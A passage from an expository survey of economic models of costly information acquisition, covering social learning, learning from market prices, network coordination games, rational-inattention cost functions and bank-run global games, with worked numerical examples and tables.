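Burguet and Vives (2000), in *Social learning and costly information acquisition*, let each group decide how much private precision to buy. At the usual cost of 0.04 per unit and with r = 0, people buy enough to bring their total precision to 5. The first group buys 4 units, uses a weight of 0.8 and passes on a precision of 3.84. The second group starts with a common precision of 4.84, so it buys only 0.16 units and passes on almost nothing. Common precision slowly approaches 5 but never exceeds it.

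With only two groups, a planner would have the first buy 4.7 units and use a weight of 0.94. The second group would then know enough to buy nothing, and the two groups' total loss, including learning costs, would fall from 0.566 to 0.538. Burguet and Vives find that people generally acquire too little information, at least once the process has run long enough. The shortfall is greatest when the planner cares about distant groups almost as much as the first. The planner would then let common precision grow almost without limit, while in the market it stays bounded.

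The ceiling exists because even the first small amount of private precision has a positive price. If that first amount costs almost nothing, as when the cost is proportional to t², common precision grows without limit, but very slowly. A formula from Vives implies that in the t² case it grows with the seventh root of the number of groups, so doubling it takes 128 times as many groups. *Herding with costly information* finds a similar condition in a more general model. When people can fine-tune their actions, they eventually learn the truth if and only if, at any positive price, however low, some of them can buy an informative signal.

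Better public information can do harm here even though nobody wants to coordinate. Suppose the first group starts with a common precision of 2 instead of 1. It buys 3 units of precision instead of 4, puts a weight of 0.6 on what it learns, and adds only 2.16 to the common precision, so the second group starts with 4.16 instead of 4.84. The first group saves 0.04 on learning, but the second and third groups together spend 0.048 more. The harm arises because the later groups learn less from the first group's actions, not because anyone overreacts to the public information, as happens in Morris and Shin's game.

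### People who infer too little from what others do

*Acquisition, (Mis)use and Dissemination of Information* (Ostrizek and Sartori, 2021) starts from the game with the basic loss, in which players acquire the efficient amount of information if they cannot see each other's actions. It then lets players respond to a noisy measure of the current average action, much as traders can decide how much to buy at each price.

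For any w, if players make the best use of the visible average, the group's loss is

w²/t + (1 − r)(1 − w)²/(q + w²b) + ct.

The only change from the game with hidden actions is the term w²b. In the running example (r = 0.5, q = 1 and c = 0.04) with b = 6, rational players cut their private precision from 3 to 1.67 because they can learn from each other for free. Their total loss falls from 0.32 to 0.267. A planner would have them choose 2.29, which would reduce the loss to 0.248.

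People may not be this good at learning from others. Ostrizek and Sartori cite evidence that people's inflation expectations depend heavily on the supermarket prices they see, even when they have accurate inflation statistics. The model therefore allows players to be "cursed", Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin's term for people who underestimate how much other people's actions reflect what those people know. A fully cursed player thinks they can learn nothing new about the state from the average action. A partly cursed player's expectations lie between those of a fully cursed player and the correct ones.

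Cursed players rely more on their own signals, and so buy better ones. This helps everyone who sees the average action.

| Players | Private precision | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1.67 | 0.267 |
| 31% cursed | 1.90 | 0.260 |
| Fully cursed | 3 | 0.320 |
| Under the planner | 2.29 | 0.248 |

A little cursedness always helps the group. Starting from rational play, a small error in how players use information barely lowers their own payoffs, because they were already at their own best choice, while the extra learning that comes with it benefits others. At higher levels of cursedness, players waste too much of the information in the average. In the example, the group does better than rational players until cursedness reaches about 58%. A single rational player among fully cursed ones would acquire a precision of only 0.84 and learn the rest by watching the others.

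The kind of public information matters for policy. Ostrizek and Sartori prove that a more accurate measure of the average action always reduces the total loss, even though it crowds out private learning. If b doubles to 12 in the example, rational players cut their precision to 1.32 and their loss falls to 0.253. But more public information about the state can harm partly cursed players when r is above 1/2 and the average is easy to observe, because it draws their attention away from the average, which they already use too little.

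### Why prices cannot reveal everything

A market price is also a noisy summary of what people do, but it affects payoffs directly, because informed traders profit from mispriced assets. In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out that this creates a paradox. If the price revealed everything that informed traders know, nobody would pay to be informed. But then the price would reveal nothing, and information would be worth buying.

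The way out is for something other than information to move the price. In a version of the model by Rahi and Zigrand (2018), in *Information Acquisition, Price Informativeness, and Welfare*, an asset is worth θ + η. Investors can pay to learn θ, but nobody can learn η. Other traders buy or sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value, which economists call noise trading. Let V be the share of the variance of θ that the price removes, and let g be the cost of information multiplied by the investors' risk aversion. Investors are indifferent about becoming informed when

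V = 1 − (e²ᵍ − 1) × Var(η)/Var(θ).

If θ and η have equal variances and g = 0.1, then V = 0.78. The amount of noise trading does not appear in the formula. More noise hides more of what informed investors know, which makes information more profitable, so more investors become informed until the price is as informative as before. For example, if all traders are equally risk-averse and the variance of the noise traders' valuations is a tenth that of θ, 59% of investors become informed. If the noise variance doubles, 84% do, and V is still 0.78.

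As the noise shrinks towards zero, so does the share of informed investors. With no noise, even a few informed investors would reveal θ, and the market has no equilibrium. Vives suggests another way to avoid this problem. If the first small amount of precision costs almost nothing, traders can keep buying a little information in every period, even as the public record gets closer to the truth.

### Two opposing externalities in a market

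Pavan and colleagues ask whether traders learn the right amount when prices reveal some of their information. Each trader submits a demand schedule, which states how much to buy at every possible price. In a simple version of the model, a trader who buys x units at price p gains

(θ − p)x − x²/2,

so the best purchase is E[θ] − p. The price equals total purchases minus a random supply shock.

One externality, the familiar one from learning, makes traders respond too weakly to their private signals. If they responded more strongly, the price would reveal more about θ and everyone could trade better, but no single trader takes this into account.

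The other externality, which works through the price, makes traders respond too strongly. It operates alone when traders do not try to learn from the price. In that case, with a prior precision of 1 and private signals of precision 3, a trader buys 0.75 units more at any given price when the signal rises by 1, while a planner would prefer a response of 0.6. If every trader wants one more unit at the current price, the price rises and they each end up with only half a unit more. Strong responses therefore do only half as much to align total purchases with the state as they would at a fixed price. But errors in individual signals still leave some traders with too much of the asset and others with too little, and the price does not correct this.

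When traders learn from the price, the balance between the two externalities depends on how good their private signals are. Throughout the table, the prior has a precision of 1, the supply shock has a precision of 30, and signal errors are independent.

| Private precision | Precision of the price as a signal of θ | Traders' response to their signals | Efficient response | Change in purchases when the price rises by 1 |
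|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 0.29 | +0.32 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 0.37 | 0.39 | +0.16 |
| 10 | 8.2 | 0.52 | 0.51 | −0.10 |
| 30 | 13.6 | 0.67 | 0.64 | −0.38 |

In the first two rows, traders know so little that they treat a high price as good news and buy more when the price rises. The learning externality is then stronger. In the last two rows, they buy less when the price rises, and the price externality is stronger. Pavan and colleagues prove that the slope of demand always indicates which externality is stronger. The two cancel when purchases do not depend on the price, which happens here at a private precision of about 6.5.

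Both externalities disappear if traders must commit to a quantity before they know the price, as firms did in Vives's large market. But this rule doesn't necessarily make traders and suppliers better off, because purchases can no longer adjust to supply.

The table suggests that cheaper information could move a market from too little learning to too much. Pavan and colleagues reach this conclusion in a 2025 version of their paper, where they simulated the model 1,000 times with randomly chosen parameters. In every case, traders bought too much information and responded too strongly to it when the efficient demand schedule sloped down, and they bought too little and responded too weakly when it sloped up. As the cost of information falls, the efficient schedule changes from sloping up to sloping down, and prices become more volatile and more informative than is efficient. The evidence for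 this pattern comes from simulations rather than a general proof.

### Which taxes work

If traders' information is fixed, a tax or subsidy proportional to the square of a trader's purchases, x, can correct how strongly traders respond to their signals. In the example, the government should charge about 0.05x² when private precision is 30 and pay about 0.11x² when it is 1. The government also needs to make smaller adjustments that depend on the price and the quantity to keep the rest of the demand schedule efficient.

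When traders choose their information, the same policy still works as long as their errors are independent. Better signals then affect the group only by reducing differences between traders' purchases, and traders value this reduction as much as the planner does.

In the full model, however, traders' signals share some errors, for instance because they read the same analysts. Buying more information reduces these shared errors too, which changes how total purchases move with the state and the supply shock. Traders ignore this effect. If demand slopes down, they buy too much information even when the tax makes them trade efficiently. Pavan and colleagues show that only one policy based on the price and a trader's own purchases leads to efficient trading, so the government cannot adjust the tax to correct learning without making trading inefficient.

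If the government can observe spending on information, it can also tax that spending when demand slopes down and subsidize it when demand slopes up. Otherwise, it can make the tax rate on trades depend on the total volume of trade. Traders do not know this volume when they submit their schedules, since a given price may reflect either demand or supply. Better information helps them forecast the tax they will pay, so the government can change the reward for learning by changing how the rate varies with volume, while keeping the average rate at the level needed for efficient trading.

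A percentage tax on transactions only does harm in this model. James Tobin proposed such a tax to discourage speculation, and several European countries levy one on share purchases. At a tax rate of k, a trader buys E[θ] − (1 + k)p. The tax changes the response to the price, which was already right given how traders used their signals, but leaves unchanged the response to private signals and the value of learning, which do need correcting.

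### When research by one group makes prices less useful to others

Pavan and colleagues assume that the asset is worth the same to all informed traders. In Rahi and Zigrand's general model, its value differs between groups of traders, for example because they have different investment opportunities. Traders can pay for a signal about what the asset is worth to their own group. The price then reflects a weighted sum of the groups' valuations, with more weight on groups with a larger number of informed traders.

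Other groups' valuations add noise to what each group learns from the price. Suppose there are three otherwise identical groups with unrelated valuations. If all their members are informed, the price removes a third of each group's uncertainty about its own valuation. If only half of the third group's members are informed, the price removes 44% of the uncertainty for each of the first two groups and 11% for the third.

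Rahi and Zigrand find that making information more expensive for the group that already pays the most for it can benefit every group. Fewer of that group's members become informed, and its members learn less from the price. But they gain because the price is further from what the asset is worth to them, so they have more profitable trades to make. The other groups learn more from the price. If their own signals are poor, this gain outweighs their loss from a price closer to their own valuations. If their signals are good, they gain less from a more informative price and may end up worse off.

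Most models of learning from prices cannot be used to determine whether everyone gains, because their noise traders buy and sell exogenous random amounts and have no preferences by which to judge their welfare. Rahi and Zigrand avoid this problem by giving every trader a valuation and a reason to trade.

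## Players who care about particular others

In the basic game, everyone wants to be near the same average action. But a firm may care mainly about the prices of its own suppliers and distributors, and a bond dealer about the few dealers it trades with. Network models replace the average with a table of links. The link g from player i to player j is the weight that i puts on matching j, and i's loss is

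(1 − sum of i's links)(a − θ)² + the sum over others of g × (a − the other's action)².

Murayama (2026), in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, illustrates this with a team of three. Bob and Carol know each other well and try to match each other. Ann is new and tries to match Bob, but nobody tries to match her. The links between Bob and Carol are 0.5 in each direction and the link from Ann to Bob is 0.2, which gives the following network matrix.

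| | Link to Ann | Link to Bob | Link to Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Carol | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Bob cares about Carol, who cares about Bob, so Bob has to think about what Carol expects him to do. Katz-Bonacich centrality adds up such chains. A player's centrality is 1 plus the sum of the values of all chains of links leading out from that player. A chain's value is the product of its link weights, multiplied by a discount factor once for each link. In this game the discount factor is t/(q + t), the weight a pure forecaster gives a private signal.

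With q = 1 and t = 3, each step between Bob and Carol contributes a factor of 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Bob's centrality is 1 + 0.375 + 0.375² + … = 1.6, and Ann's is 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 × 1.6 = 1.24. Murayama proves that a player's weight on the common estimate is the forecaster's weight times the player's centrality, so Bob's weight is 0.40 and Ann's is 0.31. Bob's weight is the same as in the running example, where everyone had r = 0.5.

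Centrality here depends on whom a player cares about. Bob's would still be 1.6 if a hundred people tried to match him.

### What central players learn

Myatt and Wallace find that central players acquire less information in total, use fewer and clearer sources, and rely more on relatively public signals. In the single-average game, a higher r has these effects on every player.

The basic model of private signals shows why central players buy less. If precision costs c per unit, each player buys

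t = 1/√c − q × centrality,

as long as this is positive. Centrality is now calculated without the discount factor, because private precision itself adjusts. When everyone's links add up to r, centrality is 1/(1 − r), and we are back to the familiar formula. At c = 0.04, Bob and Carol have a centrality of 2 and buy 3 units, while Ann has a centrality of 1.4 and buys 3.6.

We can compare this with the choices of a planner who cannot pass signals between players.

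| | Ann | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision in equilibrium | 3.6 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Efficient precision | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Weight on the common estimate in equilibrium | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Efficient weight | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

Bob's error makes him harder for both Carol and Ann to match, whereas in the basic game one player's error does not make the average harder to match. He ignores this effect on them, so he learns too little. He also relies too much on what he learns, because his private signal brings the error into his action.

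### Colleagues and competitors

In Leister (2020), *Information acquisition and welfare in network games*, links can be positive or negative, and players with many positive links learn the most. This result differs from Myatt and Wallace's because the games have different payoffs. In the loss above, a link to another player reduces the weight on the state. In Leister's game, a player's target is the state plus the sum of the others' actions, each multiplied by its link, so a positive link gives the player more reason to learn. The effect of coordination on learning depends on what we hold fixed, as with Hellwig and Veldkamp's units.

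A player's response is the amount their action rises when their own estimate of the state rises by 1. It is 1 for a player with no links. An earlier version, Leister (2015), *Information Acquisition and Response in Peer-effects Networks*, shows that the value of a better signal is proportional to the square of this response.

Suppose two colleagues have links of 0.1 to each other, and each has a link of −0.1 to and from a competitor. If q = 1, c = 0.04, and missing the target by 1 lowers a player's payoff by 1, a player with no links buys 4 units.

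| | Each colleague | The competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Precision in equilibrium | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| Precision a planner would choose | 4.3 | 2.2 |

This planner controls only how much players learn. Leister calls the equilibrium pattern inefficient bunching because the players' precisions are too close together. When links are the same in both directions, the players with the most to gain from others' learning also do the most good by learning. A well-informed colleague's action follows the state, which helps the other colleague, while a well-informed competitor hurts both. *Information acquisition and welfare in network games* applies this to financial analysts. Those who want to coordinate with many colleagues learn the most but still too little, and those who face strong competition learn less but too much.

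A single subsidy for everyone therefore cannot correct the externalities in the example, because the government would have to pay each colleague about 0.003 per unit and charge the competitor about 0.029.

Leister instead proposes publicising how much some players spend on information. If links are the same in both directions, players buy more information when others can see how much they buy, because buying more encourages their colleagues to respond to the state and discourages their competitors from doing so. Publicity is therefore useful for players who learn too little, such as the most central ones, but it would lead the competitor, who already learns too much, to buy even more.

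Strong competition can also make players act against their own information. In one of Leister's examples, three players with positive links to one another all compete with a fourth. As the competition gets stronger, the fourth player acquires less information and then none. If the competition gets stronger still, the player acquires information again but does the opposite of what the signal suggests, because when the state is high, the other three expand so much that the fourth does best to contract. That contraction helps the other three, so the fourth player learns less than would be best for the group.

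All of this reverses if links have opposite signs in the two directions, so that one player wants to match someone who wants to be different. Leister's slides use the example of a financial crisis. Ordinary traders want to buy less when others' purchases push up the price. Constrained traders, who are short of funds, can hold more when the price is high, so they benefit from others' buying. Traders learn too much in a normal market but too little when most of them are constrained. Leister suggests that regulators combine stress tests with certificates showing how much constrained traders have invested in information.

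### Pairs, and learning from neighbours

Hellwig and Veldkamp showed that complementary actions make learning complementary in a game with a continuum of players. Jiménez-Martínez (2014), in *Information acquisition interactions in two-player quadratic games*, finds that with two players, under some conditions on payoffs, strongly complementary actions make information choices substitutes. Jiménez-Martínez (2010), in *Coordination Incentives for Information Acquisition with a Finite Set of Players*, concludes that players may then choose to keep different beliefs even though they want to coordinate. If Bob and Carol secretly buy independent signals under the loss used here, Carol's learning still makes Bob's more valuable, so having only two players is not enough to cause this reversal.

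In Jiménez-Martínez (2009), *Strategic Information Acquisition in Networked Groups with "Informational Spillovers"*, the network's links determine whom players can learn from. For example, each member of a research group is an expert on one part of a problem and can learn about the other parts from neighbours, at a cost. Each member benefits when the others get closer to the truth, but does not try to match them. The efficient choice is to learn everything from a neighbour if this costs no more than the variance of what the neighbour knows, and nothing otherwise.

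In equilibrium, a member has more reason to learn from a neighbour if that neighbour's other contacts also learn from the neighbour. This result depends on a new definition of equilibrium, in which members consider how new information will change how well they expect the others to do. Efficient learning is more likely when even the least connected member has links to much of the group.

### When an announcement harms the people at the edge

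Murayama keeps private signals fixed and asks, as Morris and Shin did, whether public information can do harm. Suppose the links between Bob and Carol are 0.95, Ann's link to Bob is still 0.2, and private signals have precision 19. The players have no other information until an authority makes an announcement of precision 1. The table shows how the announcement affects the players.

| What players see | Ann's loss | Bob's loss |
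|---|---|---|
| Private signals only | 0.063 | 0.103 |
| Private signals and the announcement | 0.085 | 0.038 |
| The same, but Carol gets a separate signal of equal precision instead of the announcement | 0.059 | 0.098 |

A forecaster would give the announcement a weight of 0.05. Bob's centrality is 10.26, so he gives it a weight of 0.51, and the mean squared error of his action rises from 0.05 to 0.28. That suits Bob and Carol, who mostly want to match each other. Ann wants her action to be close to both Bob's action and the state, and the announcement moves Bob's action further from the state. If Carol doesn't hear it, Bob has no reason to overweight it, and Ann is better off than with no announcement.

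In this network, an announcement can harm Ann only if private signals are more than about 4.2 times as precise as the announcement. Her link to Bob must also be fairly weak, but not so weak that his action hardly matters to her. The three players as a group still gain from the announcement, but with seven or more people in Ann's position, the group would lose.

Murayama shows that the group never loses if each person's links add up to the same total, or if every link is equally strong in both directions. It can lose if many people follow a small, tightly linked core that does not follow them back. Murayama sees this pattern in markets where dealers trade directly with one another, while production networks tend to have hubs with few links between them. A regulator who doesn't know the network could therefore do harm by publishing information.

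Once there is some public information, a small improvement in it is less likely to do harm than the first announcement was. Better public information lowers the discount factor, which lowers everyone's centrality.

In this game, unlike Morris and Shin's, the benefits of coordination do not cancel out across the group. Murayama measures inefficiency against the choices of Angeletos and Pavan's planner. The planner's rule has the same form as the players' rule but uses a different network. In the planner's network, the link from i to j is the sum of the players' links between i and j in both directions, divided by 1 plus the total of the players' links pointing to i. Murayama also calculates centrality in this network, which we can call social centrality. Players over-respond to public information when their private centrality is higher than their social centrality.

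In the example, Bob's social centrality is 9.35, so he over-responds. But this depends on how much Ann cares about him.

| Ann's link to Bob | Bob's weight on the announcement | Efficient weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

If nobody follows Bob and Carol, they should rely on the announcement even more, because each ignores how their private errors affect the other. Ann's action stays much closer to the state, so the more she cares about Bob, the further the planner wants him to move towards her and away from the announcement. Bob's behaviour is the same in every row, so an authority cannot tell from his actions alone whether he over-responds.

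People at the edge may also keep useful information to themselves. Suppose Ann instead holds the signal that the authority announced, and must decide in advance whether to publish it. Her loss would be 0.061 if she kept it private and 0.085 if she published it, so she keeps it private, even though publishing it would reduce the three players' total loss from 0.27 to 0.16.

### Announcements when players buy their signals

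Costly learning can make the harm worse. If players with the same links can buy private precision at 0.000625 per unit, each buys 40 units when there is no public information. After an announcement of precision 1, Bob and Carol cut this to 20 and Ann to 35. Ann's loss, including what she spends on learning, rises from 0.055 to 0.087. It would have risen only to 0.066 if everyone had kept their old signals. Bob's loss falls from 0.074 to 0.049.

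If there were two people in Ann's position, the total loss would rise from 0.258 to 0.273. In Morris and Shin's game, by contrast, Colombo and Femminis proved that public precision always reduces the total loss when private precision has a constant price. In a network with a constant price, more public precision harms a player who is still buying information if

the sum over others of g × (the other's centrality)² > (own centrality)² + own centrality − 1,

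where centrality is again calculated without a discount factor. For Ann, this is 0.2 × 20² = 80 against 25 + 5 − 1 = 29.

This condition does not automatically extend to rising marginal costs or shared sources. Murayama's theorems assume fixed signals. Leister's players buy information but have no public signal. The proof that their precisions are too close together requires weak links, whereas an announcement harms Ann only when the links in the core are strong. Leister finds that strong links can also produce several equilibrium levels of learning, so even an authority that knows the whole network may not be able to predict how an announcement will change what people learn.

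## What survives when signals, costs or actions take other forms

So far, players have mostly chosen how precise their signal is, but not what it is about or the shape of its error distribution. The cost of precision has not depended on what other players do, and actions could be any number. Only some of the results hold without these assumptions.

### Learning what others know

Players who want to match another player's action gain from knowing that player's mistakes as well as the state. In *Unrestricted information acquisition*, Tommaso Denti lets players acquire any signal about the state and about one another's signals, at a mutual-information cost. Here λ is again the cost per unit of information.

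Suppose Bob and Carol have only each other to match, with r = 0.5, q = 1 and λ = 0.1. If they can learn only about the state, the errors in their actions are uncorrelated. If they can also learn about each other's signals, the correlation is 0.47. Carol's error moves Bob's target, so Bob learns something about it, and Carol learns something about Bob's for the same reason.

The example uses a rule that Denti proves for potential games with finitely many actions. In a potential game, a single function, called the potential, changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes their action. For Bob and Carol, with actions b and c, it is

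−(1 − r)[(b − θ)² + (c − θ)²] − r(b − c)².

If the product of the players' overall action probabilities is the same for two pairs of actions, then in any given state the log odds of one pair against the other equal the difference in their potentials divided by λ. A lower information cost λ therefore makes the pair with the higher potential more likely relative to the other.

With a continuum of players, as in Ui's model, this extra freedom makes no difference, because individual errors cancel in the average action.

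In a small group, this freedom can leave a game with no equilibrium. Suppose one player wants only to match the state, and a second wants only to match the first. If the cost of information is low, the second player learns about the first player's errors, and their signals then overlap. Under the mutual-information formula, each player's cost includes everything their signal reveals about the other's, whoever caused the overlap. The first player would therefore rather switch to a signal that depends only on the state, and the second would then want to learn about the new errors. Denti describes the general conditions for an equilibrium to exist as largely an open question.

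### States that are not normally distributed

We saw earlier that normal signals are a best reply to normal signals if the prior is normal. *The normality assumption in coordination games with flexible information acquisition* (Rigos, 2022) studies the same game with other priors.

If the cost of information is low enough, each player's final belief about their target is a normal distribution centred on the action they choose, with variance λ/2, whatever the prior. The expected loss from missing the target is therefore λ/2, as it was with a normal prior.

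The linear rule does not survive. A player's target T equals the player's action plus an independent normal error, so when the target is T, the average action is

T + (λ/2) × the slope of the log of the target's density at T.

If the target is normally distributed, this slope is proportional to the distance from the mean, and the average action is linear in T. With other distributions, the average action is nonlinear in T, and actions bunch around values where the target is more likely to be. When r is positive, this bunching reinforces itself, because each player's target moves towards the values that others favour. Rigos shows that a linear equilibrium exists only if the prior is normal.

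In one of Rigos's examples, with r = 0.5 and λ = 0.35, the state's distribution has one peak but the average action's has two. An economist who saw prices cluster around two levels might wrongly conclude that demand did too. In another example, the state's distribution is very close to normal but the average action's is highly skewed.

Rigos also measures how much a wrong prior about the state distorts predictions, using the area between the true and assumed densities. In some cases the error in the predicted average action is more than twenty times the error in the prior. This amplification grows with r and the price of information, and vanishes when information is free. Above some price, players' actions stop varying smoothly and the formula no longer applies.

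### Costs that make irrelevant detail useful

With a normal prior, mutual information and some other costs lead players to choose normal signals, but what the signals are about may depend on the cost. Hébert and La'O compare mutual information with the Fisher-information cost in the game with the basic loss. The Fisher-information cost is proportional to the rise in precision, summed over all the variables a player can learn about.

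Suppose players can learn about the state, which has a prior variance of 1, and about an index equal to the state plus an error of variance 0.25. The index affects nobody's payoff. A player who wants a signal of precision 3 about the state can learn about the state alone or about the average of the state and the index. The average contains half of the index's error, so the player must read it more accurately than the state alone to reach the same precision.

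Under mutual information, using the average costs 15% more than learning about the state alone, because the player also incurs a cost for what the signal reveals about the index's error. Under the Fisher cost, using the average costs 38% less, because the state and the index tend to move together, so a combination of the two moves further than either alone and is easier to measure.

If everyone relies partly on the index, its error moves the average action and creates nonfundamental volatility. Under mutual information, players learn only about their target, and the average action responds to nothing but the state. (The shared prior still dampens its response, but a fixed prior adds no movement of its own.)

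Hébert and La'O call a learning cost partially monotone if ignoring payoff-irrelevant detail never raises it. An equilibrium without nonfundamental volatility exists whatever the payoffs if the cost has this property, but for some payoffs no such equilibrium exists if it does not.

This also explains why shared errors mattered so much in the models of newspapers and party leaders. Players in those models could learn about the state only through sources that already contained the errors. The volatility came from this assumption about the available sources, and no choice of learning cost could have removed it.

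### When others' actions change the cost of learning

A second property determines whether players learn efficiently. Hébert and La'O let players learn about the average action as well as the state. Suppose the average action rises by w when the state rises by 1. Under the Fisher cost, a signal of precision t about the state then costs

ct / (1 + w²).

When players respond more strongly to what they know, the average action moves further and everyone's cost of learning falls, but no player takes this into account. With r = 0.5, q = 1 and c = 0.0544, players choose a precision of 3 and a weight of 0.6, as before. A planner would choose a precision of 4.1 and a weight of 0.77, which would lower the average loss from 0.320 to 0.311.

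Mutual information does not depend on a variable's scale, so what others do does not affect a player's cost. Hébert and La'O call this property partial invariance. A third cost, based on a measure of uncertainty called Tsallis entropy, has this property but not partial monotonicity. It leads to volatility, yet an efficient equilibrium still exists, so volatility does not show that players have learned the wrong amount.

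According to the published version of the paper, Hébert and La'O (2023), mutual information guarantees that an efficient equilibrium exists, but not that every equilibrium is efficient. The earlier example with r = 0.75 and λ = 4/27 has three equilibria, in which everyone chooses a precision of 0, 0.5 or 5. Under the basic loss, their average losses are 0.250, 0.252 and 0.244 respectively, so only the last is efficient.

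### Consumers who misread prices

The first welfare theorem states that a competitive equilibrium with complete markets is efficient, meaning nobody can gain without someone else losing. In *Inattentive Economies*, Angeletos and Sastry (2025) prove that the theorem still holds when people pay limited attention to prices, as long as the cost of attention does not depend on how information is packaged. Costs based on mutual information meet this condition. People still make mistakes, but a planner who faced the same attention costs could not do better.

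In one example, consumers buy coconuts and the supply is random. The price has to move until consumers buy whatever is available. If they respond to only half of a price change on average, the price must move twice as far as it would if they paid full attention. The effect on other consumers depends on the cost of attention.

| Cost of attention | Effect of larger price swings on the cost | Attention in equilibrium |
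|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | None | Efficient |
| Proportional to the precision of a signal about the price | Prices become easier to follow | Too high |
| Proportional to the fall in the variance of beliefs about the price | Prices become harder to follow | Too low |

The second row describes people who find it harder to tell $1.99 from $2.00 than $2.00 from $2.10. When some of them pay more attention, prices move less and become harder for the rest to tell apart. In the third row, attentive consumers help others by keeping prices steady. A planner there would prefer steadier prices, and in similar economies might close some markets. Angeletos and Sastry use the term "cognitive externality" for the effect of people's behaviour on others' attention costs.

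In a fourth example, only learning about the price is costly, and people can observe an irrelevant random event for free. The game then has a continuum of equilibria, and the worst is the one where the event doesn't affect the price. People can replace some of their private errors with a shared one at no cost. Private errors leave some consumers with too many coconuts and others with too few, but a shared error only moves the price, since the total supply is fixed.

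Angeletos and Sastry relate their theorem to Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument that prices let people act well while knowing very little. Under the condition that guarantees efficiency, prices save no attention, because people would do equally well by learning about the underlying state directly. If prices do save attention, efficiency is no longer guaranteed.

A market can be efficient even when the condition fails, because cognitive externalities can cancel out. But within a standard class of costs, only mutual information satisfies the condition, and Angeletos and Sastry note that mutual information is at odds with some laboratory and field evidence. Their theorem also requires people to have insurance against their own misreadings, which they concede is unrealistic.

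### Which externalities each model allows

These results are compatible with the inefficient learning in earlier sections, because the models allow different externalities.

| Model | Can dispersion affect others' payoffs? | Can the average action or price affect others' payoffs? | Can behaviour affect others' learning costs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hébert and La'O | No | Yes, but players must use information efficiently for the efficiency result | Yes |
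| Angeletos and Sastry | No | Yes, but complete markets prevent inefficiency from this source | Yes |

A mutual-information cost removes only the externality in the last column. It therefore guarantees an efficient equilibrium in version (a) of the game, which has the basic loss, but not in version (b), where dispersion benefits others, or in version (c), where players rely too much on their private signals.

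Learning from asset prices also belongs in the last column. In some models, traders learn freely from the price, and Angeletos and Sastry describe these models as an extreme violation of their condition.

Because so much depends on the cost function, some theorists avoid assuming a specific one. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) studies what we can predict if we assume only that players can choose their signals flexibly and that more information costs more.

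### Yes-or-no choices

A firm can change its price by a cent, but many decisions that depend on what others do are all-or-nothing. Suppose two investors each decide whether to back a project. An investor who backs it earns θ if the other does too and θ − 1 if not, and one who stays out earns nothing. If both know that θ is between 0 and 1, both investing is an equilibrium, and so is neither investing.

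Ming Yang (2015) studied a game of this kind in which investors can choose any signal about θ at a mutual-information cost. Denti reports that Yang found many equilibria. If the cost of information is very low and one investor learns only whether θ is above 0.3, the other does best to learn the same thing. The same holds for 0.6 and almost any other cutoff between 0 and 1. But with high-precision normal signals, these games usually have only one equilibrium, because investors cannot choose signals that pick out a particular cutoff.

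Morris and Yang (2022) show that the number of equilibria depends on how hard it is to distinguish nearby states. When the cost of information is based on mutual information, distinguishing 0.299 from 0.301 is no harder than distinguishing 0.1 from 0.5. If perfectly distinguishing neighbouring states is infinitely costly, only one equilibrium remains as the cost of information becomes small. Investors then act as if every share of others investing were equally likely, so in this example they invest when θ is above 0.5.

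Denti reaches the same cutoff by letting investors learn about each other's information as well as the state. If θ is 0.8, an investor who invests alone loses 0.2, while one who stays out when the other invests misses a gain of 0.8. Both investors therefore try harder to avoid the second mistake, which leads them both to invest. The cutoff is exact when the cost of learning is based on mutual information. For a wider family of costs, Denti proves only that investors become more likely to invest together as θ rises, and are more likely than average to do so when θ is above the cutoff. A follow-up by Hoshino (2018) shows that specially constructed costs can lead players to select any of the original equilibria.

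### Investigating before joining a bank run

The investors in Szkup and Trevino's model choose their precision before they have any private information, so they all have the same reason to learn. In *Coordination with sequential information acquisition* (Liao and Szkup, 2026), each player first receives a free private signal and then decides whether to pay for another. Both models have a continuum of players and normal signals.

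We can apply Liao and Szkup's model to a bank. Let θ now be the bank's strength, and suppose the bank survives if θ plus the share of depositors who stay is at least 1. A depositor who stays gains 1 if the bank survives and loses 1 if it fails, while a depositor who withdraws gets 0. In equilibrium, a bank survives if its strength is at least 0.5. Coordination failure causes banks with strengths between 0 and 0.5 to fail, even though they would have survived if everyone had stayed.

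Liao and Szkup prove that this threshold does not depend on the cost or precision of the second signal, or on how many further signals depositors can buy. At a bank of strength exactly 0.5, half of the depositors receive free signals that favour staying. Depositors whose free signals are close to the borderline pay for a second one. After seeing it, as many of them switch from staying to withdrawing as switch the other way.

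If the gain from staying differs from the loss, depositors near the borderline are unevenly divided between the two sides. But those on the smaller side are more likely to change their minds, and the two effects cancel exactly. The share who stay at the threshold is always the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

Cheaper information still leads more depositors at banks away from the threshold to make the right choice, which is to stay with a bank that survives and withdraw from one that fails.

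The result requires depositors to start with no idea how strong the bank is. If they share a pessimistic prior, the chance to investigate saves some banks, and if they share an optimistic prior, it causes some to fail. These effects are small when the prior is vague compared with the signals. Liao and Szkup consider a vague prior a good description of crises, when people are unusually uncertain. It fits less well when a bank has a long public record.

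### Who should investigate

Liao and Szkup also consider a planner who wants as many banks as possible to survive and can decide who investigates, but not who withdraws. The planner gives another signal only to pessimists, the depositors who would otherwise withdraw, because good news can persuade them to stay. Investigating can only make optimists less willing to stay. In equilibrium, depositors on both sides of the borderline between staying and withdrawing investigate, so more optimists and fewer pessimists do so than the planner would choose.

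The table shows the weakest bank that survives when all signals are equally precise.

| Signals available to each depositor | Depositors decide whether to investigate | Planner decides who investigates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

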